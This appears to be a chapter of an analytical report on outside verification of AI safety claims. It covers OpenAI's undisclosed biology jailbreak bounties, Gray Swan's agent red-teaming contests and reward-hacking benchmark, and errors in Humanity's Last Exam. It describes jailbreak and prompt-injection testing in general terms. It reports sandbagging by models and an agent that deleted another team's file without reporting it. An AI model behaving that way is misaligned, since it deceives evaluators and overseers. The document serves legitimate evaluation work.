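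Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, states that the company has not found evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". If "critical" refers to the top level of the new scale, this claim is weaker than the one Anthropic made for Fable 5 in June, because a jailbreak one level down could work on many tasks without contradicting the new claim.

The research organisation FAR.AI used a different method that needs no prize and makes a result of zero jailbreaks easier to interpret. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*) ran the same 1,500 jailbreak attempts against models from four developers. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Among the 1,000 attempts they assembled at random, they found 63 universal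 jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even among the 500 attempts designed by experts.

For those two models, Timm and colleagues report a minimum cost of finding a universal jailbreak by their method, and state that the result does not guarantee security. The same attempts broke other models many times, so finding none here is good evidence that Fable 5 resists common attacks better than Grok 4.5 does. Anthropic's bounties could not show this, because nobody offered the same people the same money to attack a competitor. But Timm and colleagues left out the most powerful kinds of attack, which cost more to run and which a well-funded attacker would be most likely to use.

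## OpenAI's biology and safety bounties: checks the public cannot read

OpenAI has offered rewards for universal jailbreaks since July 2025, mainly to test the safeguards that are meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The rules resemble those of Anthropic's private programmes. Anthropic published how many people took part, how long they worked and what they found, but OpenAI appears to have published nothing about the outcome.

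### Four rounds and no published result

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened the first round, which covered ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Participants had to find a single prompt that, from an empty chat, would get the model to answer ten questions on biological and chemical risks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set the same task for GPT-5 and required that the prompt not trigger moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the challenge to five questions and limited it to the Codex Desktop coding app. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a standing private programme and doubled the reward.

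| Applications opened | Model | Questions | Reward for a universal jailbreak | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000, first winner only | $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten with several prompts |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000, first winner only | The same |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | 5 | $25,000, first winner only | Smaller sums at OpenAI's discretion |
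| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | Not stated | $50,000 | Smaller sums at OpenAI's discretion |

OpenAI invited people from a vetted list of biology testers and considered applications from others with experience in red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Everyone it accepted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the first three rounds, the agreement covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". The July 2026 announcement also requires an agreement but does not describe its terms.

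An agreement that broad restricts participants who fail to break the model as well as those who succeed. A specialist who spent 100 hours on GPT-5 without breaking it probably could not say so publicly, even though the failed attempt would be evidence in OpenAI's favour. Someone who thought OpenAI had wrongly rejected a winning entry could complain only to OpenAI.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a result from any of the four rounds. It doubled the reward without disclosing whether anyone had won the old one. On the same day, it published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), whose chapter on safeguards covers automated attacks and tests by four private firms and AISI but does not mention the bounty. OpenAI has also replaced the GPT-5.5 round's web announcement with the July text.

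Outsiders can only guess at the outcome from changes in the rules. Under Schechter's scheme, a company raises a reward that nobody has claimed, so the doubling might mean that nobody had won the $25,000. The cut from ten questions to five might mean the same, since it makes the challenge easier. A prompt with an independent 80% chance of working on each question would clear all ten 11% of the time and all five 33% of the time. But OpenAI might instead have paid a winner, fixed the weakness and raised the reward for finding another, or it might just have wanted more applicants.

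The first-winner rule makes an unclaimed reward harder to interpret, because it may discourage specialists from trying. A specialist who expects to need 100 hours, at $100 an hour, should try for $25,000 only if the chance of winning is above 40%, or for $50,000 only if it is above 20%. With nine equally skilled rivals, each participant has at most a 10% chance of being first, and participants may not know how many rivals they have. The July announcement neither repeats the first-winner rule nor promises to pay later winners. Secrecy may also deter some of the best testers, since many of them work partly for reputation.

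The challenge also covers only part of what worries OpenAI. According to the system card, the company expects would-be attackers to probe persistently for help with many steps, and it is less concerned about one answer slipping past one layer of defence. Such an attacker could write a new prompt for each question. Succeeding that way would have earned $10,000 in the 2025 rounds and whatever OpenAI chose to pay in April 2026. Even an announcement that nobody had won the top prize would not have ruled out that kind of success.

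A published result would still be useful, because the card's other biology figures do not show how hard a universal jailbreak is to find. OpenAI reports that its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases in a deliberately difficult test set. If the system missed each dangerous answer independently 5.2% of the time, an attacker would get five in a row past it about once in 2.6 million attempts. A universal jailbreak makes those misses happen together, so the true figure depends on how easy one is to find. The bounty tests this, but only OpenAI and perhaps the participants know the result.

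### A public bounty that excludes jailbreaks

In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on Bugcrowd. It mainly covers agents, which act for a user in a browser or other software. One target is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that takes control of somebody else's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private data. OpenAI also pays for ways to make its agents take forbidden actions at scale on OpenAI's own website, for outputs that reveal proprietary information about how its models reason, and for ways around account bans.

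The public programme excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI refers people interested in them to its occasional private campaigns. The programme also excludes breaches of OpenAI's content rules that cause no demonstrable harm, such as getting a model to be rude or to repeat something a search engine would find. Jailbreaks are the kind of finding that could most directly refute a claim about safeguards, and the private campaigns pay for them under a non-disclosure agreement.

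The rules also require a report to describe a flaw that OpenAI can fix. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes the company as saying that it wants to reward bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". This is a reasonable use of a product team's budget. But the 59-author report of 2020 argued that developers should value accurate information about a model even when they have no remedy. Under OpenAI's rules, a tester who proves a claim false without suggesting a fix may earn nothing.

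The maximum reward is $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible problem that comes with clear steps for fixing it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI sets every amount at its own discretion. Pogorelec reports that a critical security flaw in ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of $30,000, four times as much.

For prompt injection and data theft, the attack has to work at least 50% of the time. This makes reports much easier to check, because staff who try such an attack ten times will almost certainly see it work at least once. Confirming that the rate is at least 50% is harder. An attack that works 60% of the time has about a one in six chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten attempts, so staff would wrongly reject a fair number of valid reports unless they made more attempts.

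The threshold is a poor measure of danger, though, because an attacker who can plant text in front of 10,000 agents and succeeds 5% of the time takes control of 500 of them. The programme's rules partly account for this by accepting less reliable attacks with a high impact, if the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke.

Prompt injection is also one of the few areas where the public bounty is relevant to a published score. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports a perfect score for its flagship model against known attacks that arrive through connectors, which link the model to services such as email. The score covers only known attacks, so a new attack that won a bounty would not refute it, but a list of winning attacks would help readers judge how much the score leaves out.

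### Six rewards

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the programme as too narrow and too opaque. According to the post, OpenAI had rewarded only six reports, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250. Since $250 is also the minimum, every payment in those months must have been that amount.

The figures fit an earlier snapshot of the programme's Bugcrowd page. In *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, Quinn reported that the page listed two rewards, averaging $500, a few days after the launch. If the next four were all $250, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 in total by June, whereas Anthropic paid $55,000 for a single week's demo. Quinn also counted 417 rewards in OpenAI's security programme, or about 12 a month since it opened in 2023. The safety programme had made six in the two to three months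 since its public launch, or two to three a month. The forum post says the safety programme started in July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it publicly. If so, the monthly rate was lower.

The author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust, but also suggests that too few people may know about the programme, or that OpenAI may interpret the rules narrowly to save money. The small rewards may matter as much as any of these. At $100 an hour, $250 pays for two and a half hours of work, which is enough to justify reporting a flaw found by chance but not searching for one. Most participants at DEF CON in 2024 also arrived with jailbreaks, which this programme does not accept. Six rewards are therefore weak evidence that few flaws exist.

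Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI does not publish which reports it has accepted or rejected, or why. The author asks it to publish real examples of both, in as much detail as is safe. This would also help testers avoid working on reports that OpenAI won't pay for. OpenAI does not appear to have replied.

The author also wants a much lower reproducibility threshold, perhaps a single success, because a terrorist group needs a jailbreak to work only once. This is a good argument about danger, since an attacker can keep trying, but the number of attempts still matters because an attack that works once in 1,000 tries may get an account banned long before it succeeds. Staff also need some way to distinguish such a rare success from an invented report. OpenAI could ask testers for a complete log of their attempts and base payment on how many attempts each success took.

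Other developers offered the public little more. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, compared the bounties of seven companies. It found none at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. Meta limited its programme to privacy and security, and Google accepted several kinds of attack on its models but not jailbreaks. The institute listed only Anthropic as paying for jailbreaks. For OpenAI, it listed an early-access scheme with no announced payments but left out the biology bounty, which opened that month. According to the forum post, Google still excluded jailbreaks a year later, and Anthropic, like OpenAI, required selected participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

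A non-disclosure agreement that protects a company's information does not normally stop the company from releasing totals, so OpenAI could probably publish them. Anthropic's agreements restrict its participants, but Anthropic has still published how many people took part, their hours and their results.

### A contest that anyone could read

In 2025 OpenAI also ran a much more open contest, inviting the public to find safety problems in gpt-oss-20b, one of its open-weight models. The contest ran on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Durner, who won a prize, reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that it drew more than 600 entries and that the jurors came from several leading AI companies. Fifteen teams, including winners and honourable mentions, presented their work at a closing symposium, which opened with talks by researchers from OpenAI and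 Anthropic.

Teams published their write-ups. Durner's favourite, by Charles Ye and Jasmine C., described a way past the model's safeguards and included code that others could run. Because the weights were open, the two could study the model's internal activity to explain why the attack worked, which participants in the biology bounty cannot do with an ordinary ChatGPT account. The attack also worked on OpenAI's o4-mini, so the public contest produced evidence about a product whose weights outsiders couldn't examine.

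Durner's results included cases of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse when it appears to recognise a test. This is a problem for anyone who relies on evaluation scores, and a contest that paid only for forbidden answers would have given entrants no reason to look for it.

The contest is an imperfect precedent for the biology bounty. Once OpenAI had released the weights, anyone could attack gpt-oss-20b in private for as long as they liked, and OpenAI could not withdraw the copies. Publishing another weakness therefore added less risk than it would for a closed model, where the company can watch for attacks and block accounts. But Ye and Jasmine C.'s result shows that publishing an attack on an open model can expose a closed one to attack.

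### The case for secrecy

Software companies usually fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details. Publishing after a fix is riskier with a universal jailbreak, because a variation may still work after the developer blocks the reported one. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours. According to OpenAI's card, the company worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones.

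The possible harm is also greater in biology than in most software. Publishing a jailbreak that works on every question would give readers a reusable way to get help from the model, including some who might have been unable to find the jailbreak themselves. The questions are also sensitive because they show which steps the company thinks an attacker would struggle with. For this reason, OpenAI does not publish its scenarios for new biological threats, though it has shown them to selected outside experts.

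These are strong reasons to keep the prompts, the model's answers and probably the questions secret, but they don't apply to the number of participants. Disclosing that somebody succeeded might encourage a few attackers, but OpenAI already says in the card that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model.

If OpenAI publishes nothing, the bounty can still improve its safeguards by revealing weaknesses the company can work on, but the public gets no evidence. If a company stays silent whether or not somebody wins, readers can't infer anything about the outcome from its silence. But if it announces 80% of unclaimed prizes and only 20% of claimed ones, silence is four times as likely after a win, so readers who hear nothing should multiply the odds that somebody won by four. Companies that publish only good results give readers the same reason to suspect a win, and an outsider who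 doesn't know the company's policy can't tell how much to infer from its silence.

A company can avoid the problem by promising, before a round starts, to publish the result whatever happens, as Vercel did for its sandbox challenge.

### What OpenAI could publish without the attacks

The simplest option is for OpenAI to publish a short table of totals after each round. It would give the number of people invited, the number who tried, their hours and attempts, and the number of universal and partial jailbreaks they found. Readers could then calculate the same kind of upper bound that Anthropic's figures allow. They would also need the refusal rate on ordinary requests. OpenAI would probably have to leave out results for individual questions, because these could show attackers which topics the safeguards cover least well.

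A table like this would be most useful if it included near misses. In its rules, OpenAI promised the top reward for a "true universal jailbreak", and it decides which submissions qualify. If a prompt got the model to answer four of the five questions, or all five but set off moderation once, a report of "no universal jailbreaks" would be accurate but would leave out most of what a reader wanted to know.

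OpenAI already publishes some figures of this kind. It describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The best attack it found succeeded on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, though the zero applies only to that attack. Readers learn the effort and the results without learning the method. OpenAI gives less information about the testing by the four private firms. They tested for more than a month, and OpenAI writes that it dealt with all their findings before launch, but it doesn't say how many there were.

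The card's account of AISI's work is the most useful precedent because it reports bad news. Without describing an attack, it states that the institute succeeded in every round, roughly how fast, and that the jailbroken model kept its abilities. But AISI had much more help than an ordinary attacker, since it could see the exact wording of the policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and live feedback on whether a message had been flagged. Its results show that skilled testers with this access can break the cybersecurity safeguards quickly. Results from the bounty could show the public how long someone with an ordinary account would take to break the biological safeguards, which AISI's results do not.

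Totals from OpenAI would still depend on its honesty and its judgement about borderline entries. An outside body could check both if it received a copy of the questions and pass marks before the round, received each entry at the same time as OpenAI, and reviewed the rejections. It could then publish the totals and state whether it agreed with OpenAI's decisions. It would need biologists to mark the answers, but it would not need the model's weights.

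SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that an outside group can publish findings about biological safeguards without making them easier to break. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, received access on 26 October and gave OpenAI its first findings four days later. When OpenAI switched off the separate filters, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards had refused these requests throughout. SecureBio published both the weakness and the fix in December, about two weeks after the model's release.

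This was a set of prepared tests, not a contest to find new attacks, so it cannot replace the bounty's missing results. But SecureBio published the findings on its own site. A body that certified a bounty would need the same freedom to publish, agreed before the round began, because otherwise OpenAI could still release only the rounds that nobody won.

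## Contests run by a third party: the Gray Swan Arena

A developer that runs its own contest decides who wins, as Anthropic did with its jailbreak prizes. It can also keep the results private, as OpenAI has with its biology bounty. Gray Swan, an AI security start-up in Pittsburgh, runs contests in which the public attacks models from many developers at once, on a website called the Arena. Since September 2024 it has run 19 contests, tested 147 models and paid more than $1 million in prizes, according to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company's public record of its safety tests.

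The main advantage of a shared contest is that it allows comparison between different developers' models, which Anthropic's bounties could not offer because they covered only its own. The same crowd attacks every model under the same rules, and no developer decides alone what counts as a break. However, an outside organiser knows less about each model than its developer does, and has to invent the task the model performs during the attacks.

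### The 2025 agent competition

Gray Swan and AISI ran a contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025 in which participants attacked agents with simulated tools. The organisers' paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), covers 22 models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Amazon, xAI, Meta, Cohere and Mistral, including several that their developers had not yet released. Participants did not know which model they were attacking.

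The organisers wrote 44 scenarios and introduced them in four weekly waves. Each scenario gave the agent a job with rules and gave participants a goal that required the agent to break them. One agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and participants had to make it reveal another patient's record. Another sold medicines and was instructed to respect a legal limit of $35 per vial of insulin. Participants had to get it to sell at least 1,250 vials at $350 or more.

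Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke its rules repeatedly on every goal, though Anthropic's Claude models did so least often. The prize pool was $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attack.

An AI judge ruled first on each submission, and participants could appeal to human experts at AISI. AISI and the US AI Safety Institute coordinated the judging. This is better than having a developer judge attacks on its own product, but it probably errs towards accepting too many attacks, because participants have a reason to appeal wrong rejections but not to report wrong acceptances. When the organisers later selected attacks for a benchmark, they filtered them with a stricter AI judge, which suggests that some of the 62,000 were weak.

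Unlike the DEF CON reports, a violation in this contest doesn't show that a developer's model card is false, because the organisers wrote the rules that the agents broke. But it does contradict any claim that a model reliably follows the instructions of the business that deploys it, so none of the eight developers could have made that claim without qualification after the contest.

### The relaunch of October 2026

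Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with its largest contest so far, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the start-up Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for the contest, IPI Black, which added scenarios each week until 2 November. "IPI" stands for indirect prompt injection, where the attack arrives in text that the agent reads while it works, rather than from the agent's user as in a direct attack.

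All models on the public Arena have their guardrails on, so the contests mainly test claims about safeguards. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for developers, sometimes with unguarded models, where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements.

Gray Swan hides the models' names during Arena contests but can publish them afterwards, as it did for the 2025 competition and for Hazard Hunt, a contest that ended on 27 November 2026. The break rates it lists for Hazard Hunt range from 0.3% of attempts for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Results from IPI Black can contradict a particular developer's claim only if Gray Swan also names the models and describes which guardrails each one had. After the 2025 contest, the organisers planned to release test cases but run their ranking privately and update it through new contests, so that developers could not tune their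 models to it.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. In the first contest, in 2024, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the models from OpenAI and Anthropic within about a day. Models have improved since then, but if they take longer to break in a 2026 contest, part of the reason may be that fewer capable people are trying. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates, and it invites the best performers to do paid testing work, which may attract more capable people.

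### What a success rate measures

The 2025 contest's success rate depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per user session. Dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%. The main measure in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* divides successes by user sessions, each of which can contain several attempts, and averages 12.7%. Both figures are correct, but a developer that wanted to look good would quote the lower one, and a company selling security tests might prefer the higher one.

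The average also combines two very different rates, 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. Suppose two models both have exactly these rates, but participants use indirect attacks in 20% of their sessions against one model and 50% against the other. The overall rates would be 10% and 16%, so readers would see a clear difference between two equally robust models.

Prize rules affect which agents participants attack. The 2025 contest rewarded the total number of breaks, speed, and being first to break a target. Participants who want a high total will keep attacking whichever agent is easiest to break, and those who want a first break will look for an agent nobody has broken yet. Hiding the models' names stops participants from choosing a famous company's model, but they may need only a few tries to find out which agents are weak.

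An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. A contest has two models under code names, and model A is twice as hard to break as model B for both experts and novices. Experts succeed in 6% of their attempts on A and 12% on B, while novices succeed in 1% and 2%. The organiser offers a large bonus for breaking A because it has held out longer, so most of the experts attack A.

| | Model A (sturdier, with bonus) | Model B |
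|---|---|---|
| Experts' successes | 540 of 9,000 (6%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |
| Novices' successes | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 180 of 9,000 (2%) |
| All successes | 550 of 10,000 (5.5%) | 300 of 10,000 (3%) |

The published rate makes A look almost twice as vulnerable as B. If experts and novices had each split their attempts evenly between the two models, the rates would have been 3.5% for A and 7% for B. The organiser could prevent this reversal by assigning participants to models at random, or reveal it by reporting results for experts and novices separately.

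Contest participants can differ widely in skill. In one set of Arena results covering 26 models, Gray Swan counts 4,508 participants, of whom 1,179 broke anything. A ranking of the models can therefore depend on which ones about a quarter of the participants chose to attack.

Crowd rankings still have some value. In the example, experts are six times as successful as novices, so no division of their effort could distort the ratio between the models by more than a factor of six. The gap between the best and worst models in Hazard Hunt is 38-fold. Unless the skilled participants were extraordinarily concentrated on particular models and far better than the rest, most of that gap probably reflects differences between the models, though two neighbours in the ranking could easily be in the wrong order.

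### Attacks that carry over

In the 2025 contest, an attack that worked on one model often worked on another. The organisers measured this by trying the successful attacks on each model against the others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on less robust ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One attack, with only the request changed, worked on 58% of the goals for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

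The 62,000 successes therefore represent fewer than 62,000 separate weaknesses. A participant who had spent days on a difficult model could then succeed easily against others, which raised the success rates of attacks on models that nobody had studied closely. OpenAI's o3 was added late, when participants had weeks of practice and a stock of attacks that worked on other models. The organisers warn that this may also have inflated the success rate of attacks on o3.

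One remedy is to run the same attacks against every model. The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks for their Agent Red Teaming benchmark and tried them on 19 models. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the goals with a single attack per goal, and most did so on nearly all the goals with ten. The organisers found little connection between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks, which weakens any claim that a newer model is safer because it is more capable.

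Replaying attacks removes the differences in effort but favours models that were not in the contest. The benchmark has about 107 attacks per goal, including up to five that had already succeeded against each contest model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini had not been in the contest, so the benchmark contained no attacks that people had developed against them. The attacks still worked well on both, which is good evidence that both were vulnerable, but it would be unfair to rank them above a contest model because of a small difference in score.

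### Fixed scenarios instead of a crowd

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which tests new models on 17 benchmarks that Gray Swan's own researchers write. The jailbreak and prompt injection benchmarks use attacks from Arena contests, so they still depend on what contestants found earlier. Other benchmarks need no attacker, such as the one for reward hacking, which measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task.

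Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes that test as 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%.

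This comparison is fairer than a contest's because nobody chose to spend more effort on one model than on another. But 25 scenarios are a small sample of agents' work. The score is an average over scenarios, so a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of models a few points apart is uncertain, though the gap between the top and bottom of the table is beyond doubt.

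As with contest results, it matters what a percentage measures. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports a 94.3% chance that at least one of 15 different prompt injections would succeed against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, compared with 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. Faisal instead gives the 94.3% as the share of attempts that succeeded. If the attacks were independent, that share would be about 17%, much closer to the same model's 11.4% in Hazard Hunt.

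A contest and a fixed test can contradict different claims.

| What a developer might claim | Contest | Fixed scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| "Our agent never obeys instructions hidden in a web page" | One confirmed break refutes it, even if the attack is new | One confirmed break refutes it, but only if an attack already in the set works |
| "Our agent resists attacks better than our competitors' agents" | A large gap in the other direction is evidence against it; a small one is not | Stronger evidence, since every model faces the same attacks |
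| "Our agent cheats in less than 1% of ordinary tasks" | Cannot test it, because participants are trying to cause failures | Can contradict it if the scenarios resemble the developer's tasks and there are enough runs |
| "Our filter blocks 99% of attacks" | Cannot refute it unless participants' attacks resemble the ones the developer counted | Cannot refute it unless the two sets of attacks are similar |

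Gray Swan keeps the benchmark items private to keep them out of training data, so an outsider who doubts a score can't rerun the test. The tracker replaces a developer's unverifiable score with one from somebody who has less reason to inflate it, but readers still have to trust whoever ran the test.

### The organiser's customers

Gray Swan earns money from companies whose models it ranks. It helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stress-test models before release, according to Kahn, and it sells private evaluations to developers. Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind also helped pay for the prizes in IPI Black. Gray Swan could lose a contract if a ranking embarrassed a large customer.

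Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control over the results, InternetUA reports. Faisal adds that the company has a written conflict-of-interest policy and publishes free data for each model and environment. Gray Swan also promises to publish every result. In Arena contests, the hidden names prevent participants from going easy on a sponsor.

The early results give some reason to believe these promises. Google DeepMind is a customer and a sponsor, but one of its models came last for reward hacking. Nvidia is working with Gray Swan on 12 new benchmarks, but its Nemotron model did worst at resisting prompt injection. The reward hacking results might still look suspicious, because OpenAI and Anthropic, both customers, took the top seven places.

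Customers could still gain an advantage without anyone altering a score. A developer that pays for private tests learns the kinds of scenario Gray Swan's researchers tend to write, and can fix the weaknesses those tests find before the public ranking appears. Its model may then do better on Gray Swan's tests than on those of an unfamiliar evaluator. The tracker could reveal this by marking which models Gray Swan had tested privately. Readers would also want to know whether a contest's sponsors receive the winning attacks before Gray Swan uses them in a benchmark.

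If Gray Swan finds a serious flaw in a model during a private arena, the non-disclosure agreements may also prevent it from mentioning the flaw in a public report on that model. The report would then describe the public tests accurately but mislead readers about what Gray Swan knows.

Gray Swan may also be starting to rank its own work. On 2 December it added a prompt-injection result for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet". If the label means that Gray Swan hardened the model itself, the company has an interest in how much that version outscores the original. The same update added a credit for Meta to the reward-hacking benchmark. Meta's role needs explaining because the benchmark ranks its competitors.

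A firm that sells security testing also benefits when agents in general look unsafe, whichever one ranks first. This affects how the firm describes results more than the results themselves. In the abstract of the 2025 paper, for example, the organisers report that nearly all agents broke their rules within 10 to 100 queries on most goals. The organisers had selected those queries from attacks that had already succeeded, so an attacker starting from nothing would probably need more.

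AISI's involvement in the 2025 contest was a partial check on commercial interests, because the institute has no models or tests to sell. But it was not a detached reviewer, since it helped pay for the contest, coordinated the judging and co-wrote the paper. For the tracker, Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks, run them and publish the scores. A government institute could hold a copy of the private questions and rerun a random sample of each month's results, which would let outsiders rely on the scores without seeing the questions.

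## Paying for errors in a benchmark and for repeats of published results

Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private, so outsiders can't look for mistakes in them. Most of the questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a widely used test of expert knowledge, are public. HLE has 2,500 questions in mathematics, science and the humanities, with short answers that a program can mark. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it by paying experts to write questions that AI models got wrong. They then offered rewards for finding errors in it.

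### How a wrong answer could win a prize

Each contributor submitted a question, its answer and a written solution. The organisers put the question to several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. A multiple-choice question passed if the models did worse on average than random guessing. Reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed the remaining questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the HLE paper published in *Nature*, lists prizes of $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author.

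A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the contributor's answer is wrong. In the second case, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter for difficulty. A contributor who made an honest mistake may then still be in line for a prize.

This filter can turn a low error rate into a high one. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 passed. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong answer key and all of those passed, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000, or 27%. The real share may have been lower, since models sometimes make the same mistake as the contributor and some attempts may have been revisions of the same question.

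*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, provides some direct evidence that faulty questions are more common among the hard ones. After the models were tested, reviewers re-examined 40 questions. They recommended revising or removing 16 of the 20 that the fewest models had answered correctly, but only 5 of 20 that every model had answered correctly.

HLE depended on its reviewers to catch such questions. But Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) disclose in *Humanity's Last Exam* that reviewers did not have to fully verify a solution if this would take more than five minutes. A chemist can judge in that time whether a question is clear and suitably difficult, but may need an afternoon to check an answer that rests on an obscure measurement.

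### The error bounty of early 2025

The organisers opened an error bounty about a month after announcing the benchmark and closed it on 21 March 2025. They wanted reports of "harder-to-notice issues" and would pay only for major errors in the questions or answers, not for typos. Scale AI's published terms gave priority to the first person to report an error and excluded errors the organisers already knew about.

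The terms set no reward amounts. The organisers alone decided what counted as an error and how serious it was. They guaranteed no reward "regardless of severity or impact", and could revoke one at any time. Anyone who posted a question or an error publicly would be disqualified. In return, the organisers promised to publish a list of the reports under review and those that had earned a reward.

In April, the organisers finalised the public set at 2,500 questions, down from 2,700. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) explains that they removed every error "correctly flagged" through the bounty, along with questions whose answers were easy to find on the web. They replaced some of the removed questions with spare ones. The drop of 200 therefore doesn't show how many errors the bounty found.

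### FutureHouse's 29% and the organisers' 18%

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, tried its software on HLE's biology and chemistry questions and noticed errors in them. It then had biologists and chemists examine the answers and the reasoning behind them, with help from its AI tools. The forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) quotes FutureHouse's finding that 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only questions in the two subjects had answers with "directly conflicting evidence in peer reviewed literature".

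The margin of 3.7 points is surprisingly narrow. The usual formula for a random sample requires about 580 questions for that margin, but HLE has only about 450 in biology, medicine and chemistry, including those with images. FutureHouse may have checked part of this fixed set to estimate the rate for the whole set, which allows a narrower margin. If so, the margin does not account for the possibility that another team of experts would have judged the same questions differently.

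An answer can also conflict with the literature without being wrong. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the answer key gave oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people have made only five atoms of it, that it is predicted to be a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases omit it. According to another answer, adult snakeflies had been recorded feeding on nectar. FutureHouse found no such record, though it allowed that somebody might have seen it once. The first answer looks wrong on almost any reading. The second might be correct, but it fails the standard HLE's own reviewers had to apply, that a question should have an "objectively correct, univocal answer".

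The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported the finding as the share of answers that were incorrect or misleading. It also noted that FutureHouse had released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and estimated the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%. They say the rate would be 25% if a single dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method. This difference in rules accounts for more than half of the gap between 18% and 29%. The rest could come from a different mix of questions or a different definition of a conflict.

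The share of questions flagged as wrong depends heavily on how many experts must object. Suppose three experts check every question in a set where 20% of the answers are wrong. Each expert spots a wrong answer 60% of the time and mistakenly objects to a correct one 5% of the time, independently of the others. If one objection is enough, the experts flag 30% of the questions, and more than a third of those have correct answers. If two are required, they flag 14% and miss about a third of the wrong answers. Neither rule gives the true 20%, so FutureHouse's 29% could be too high and the organisers' 18% too low.

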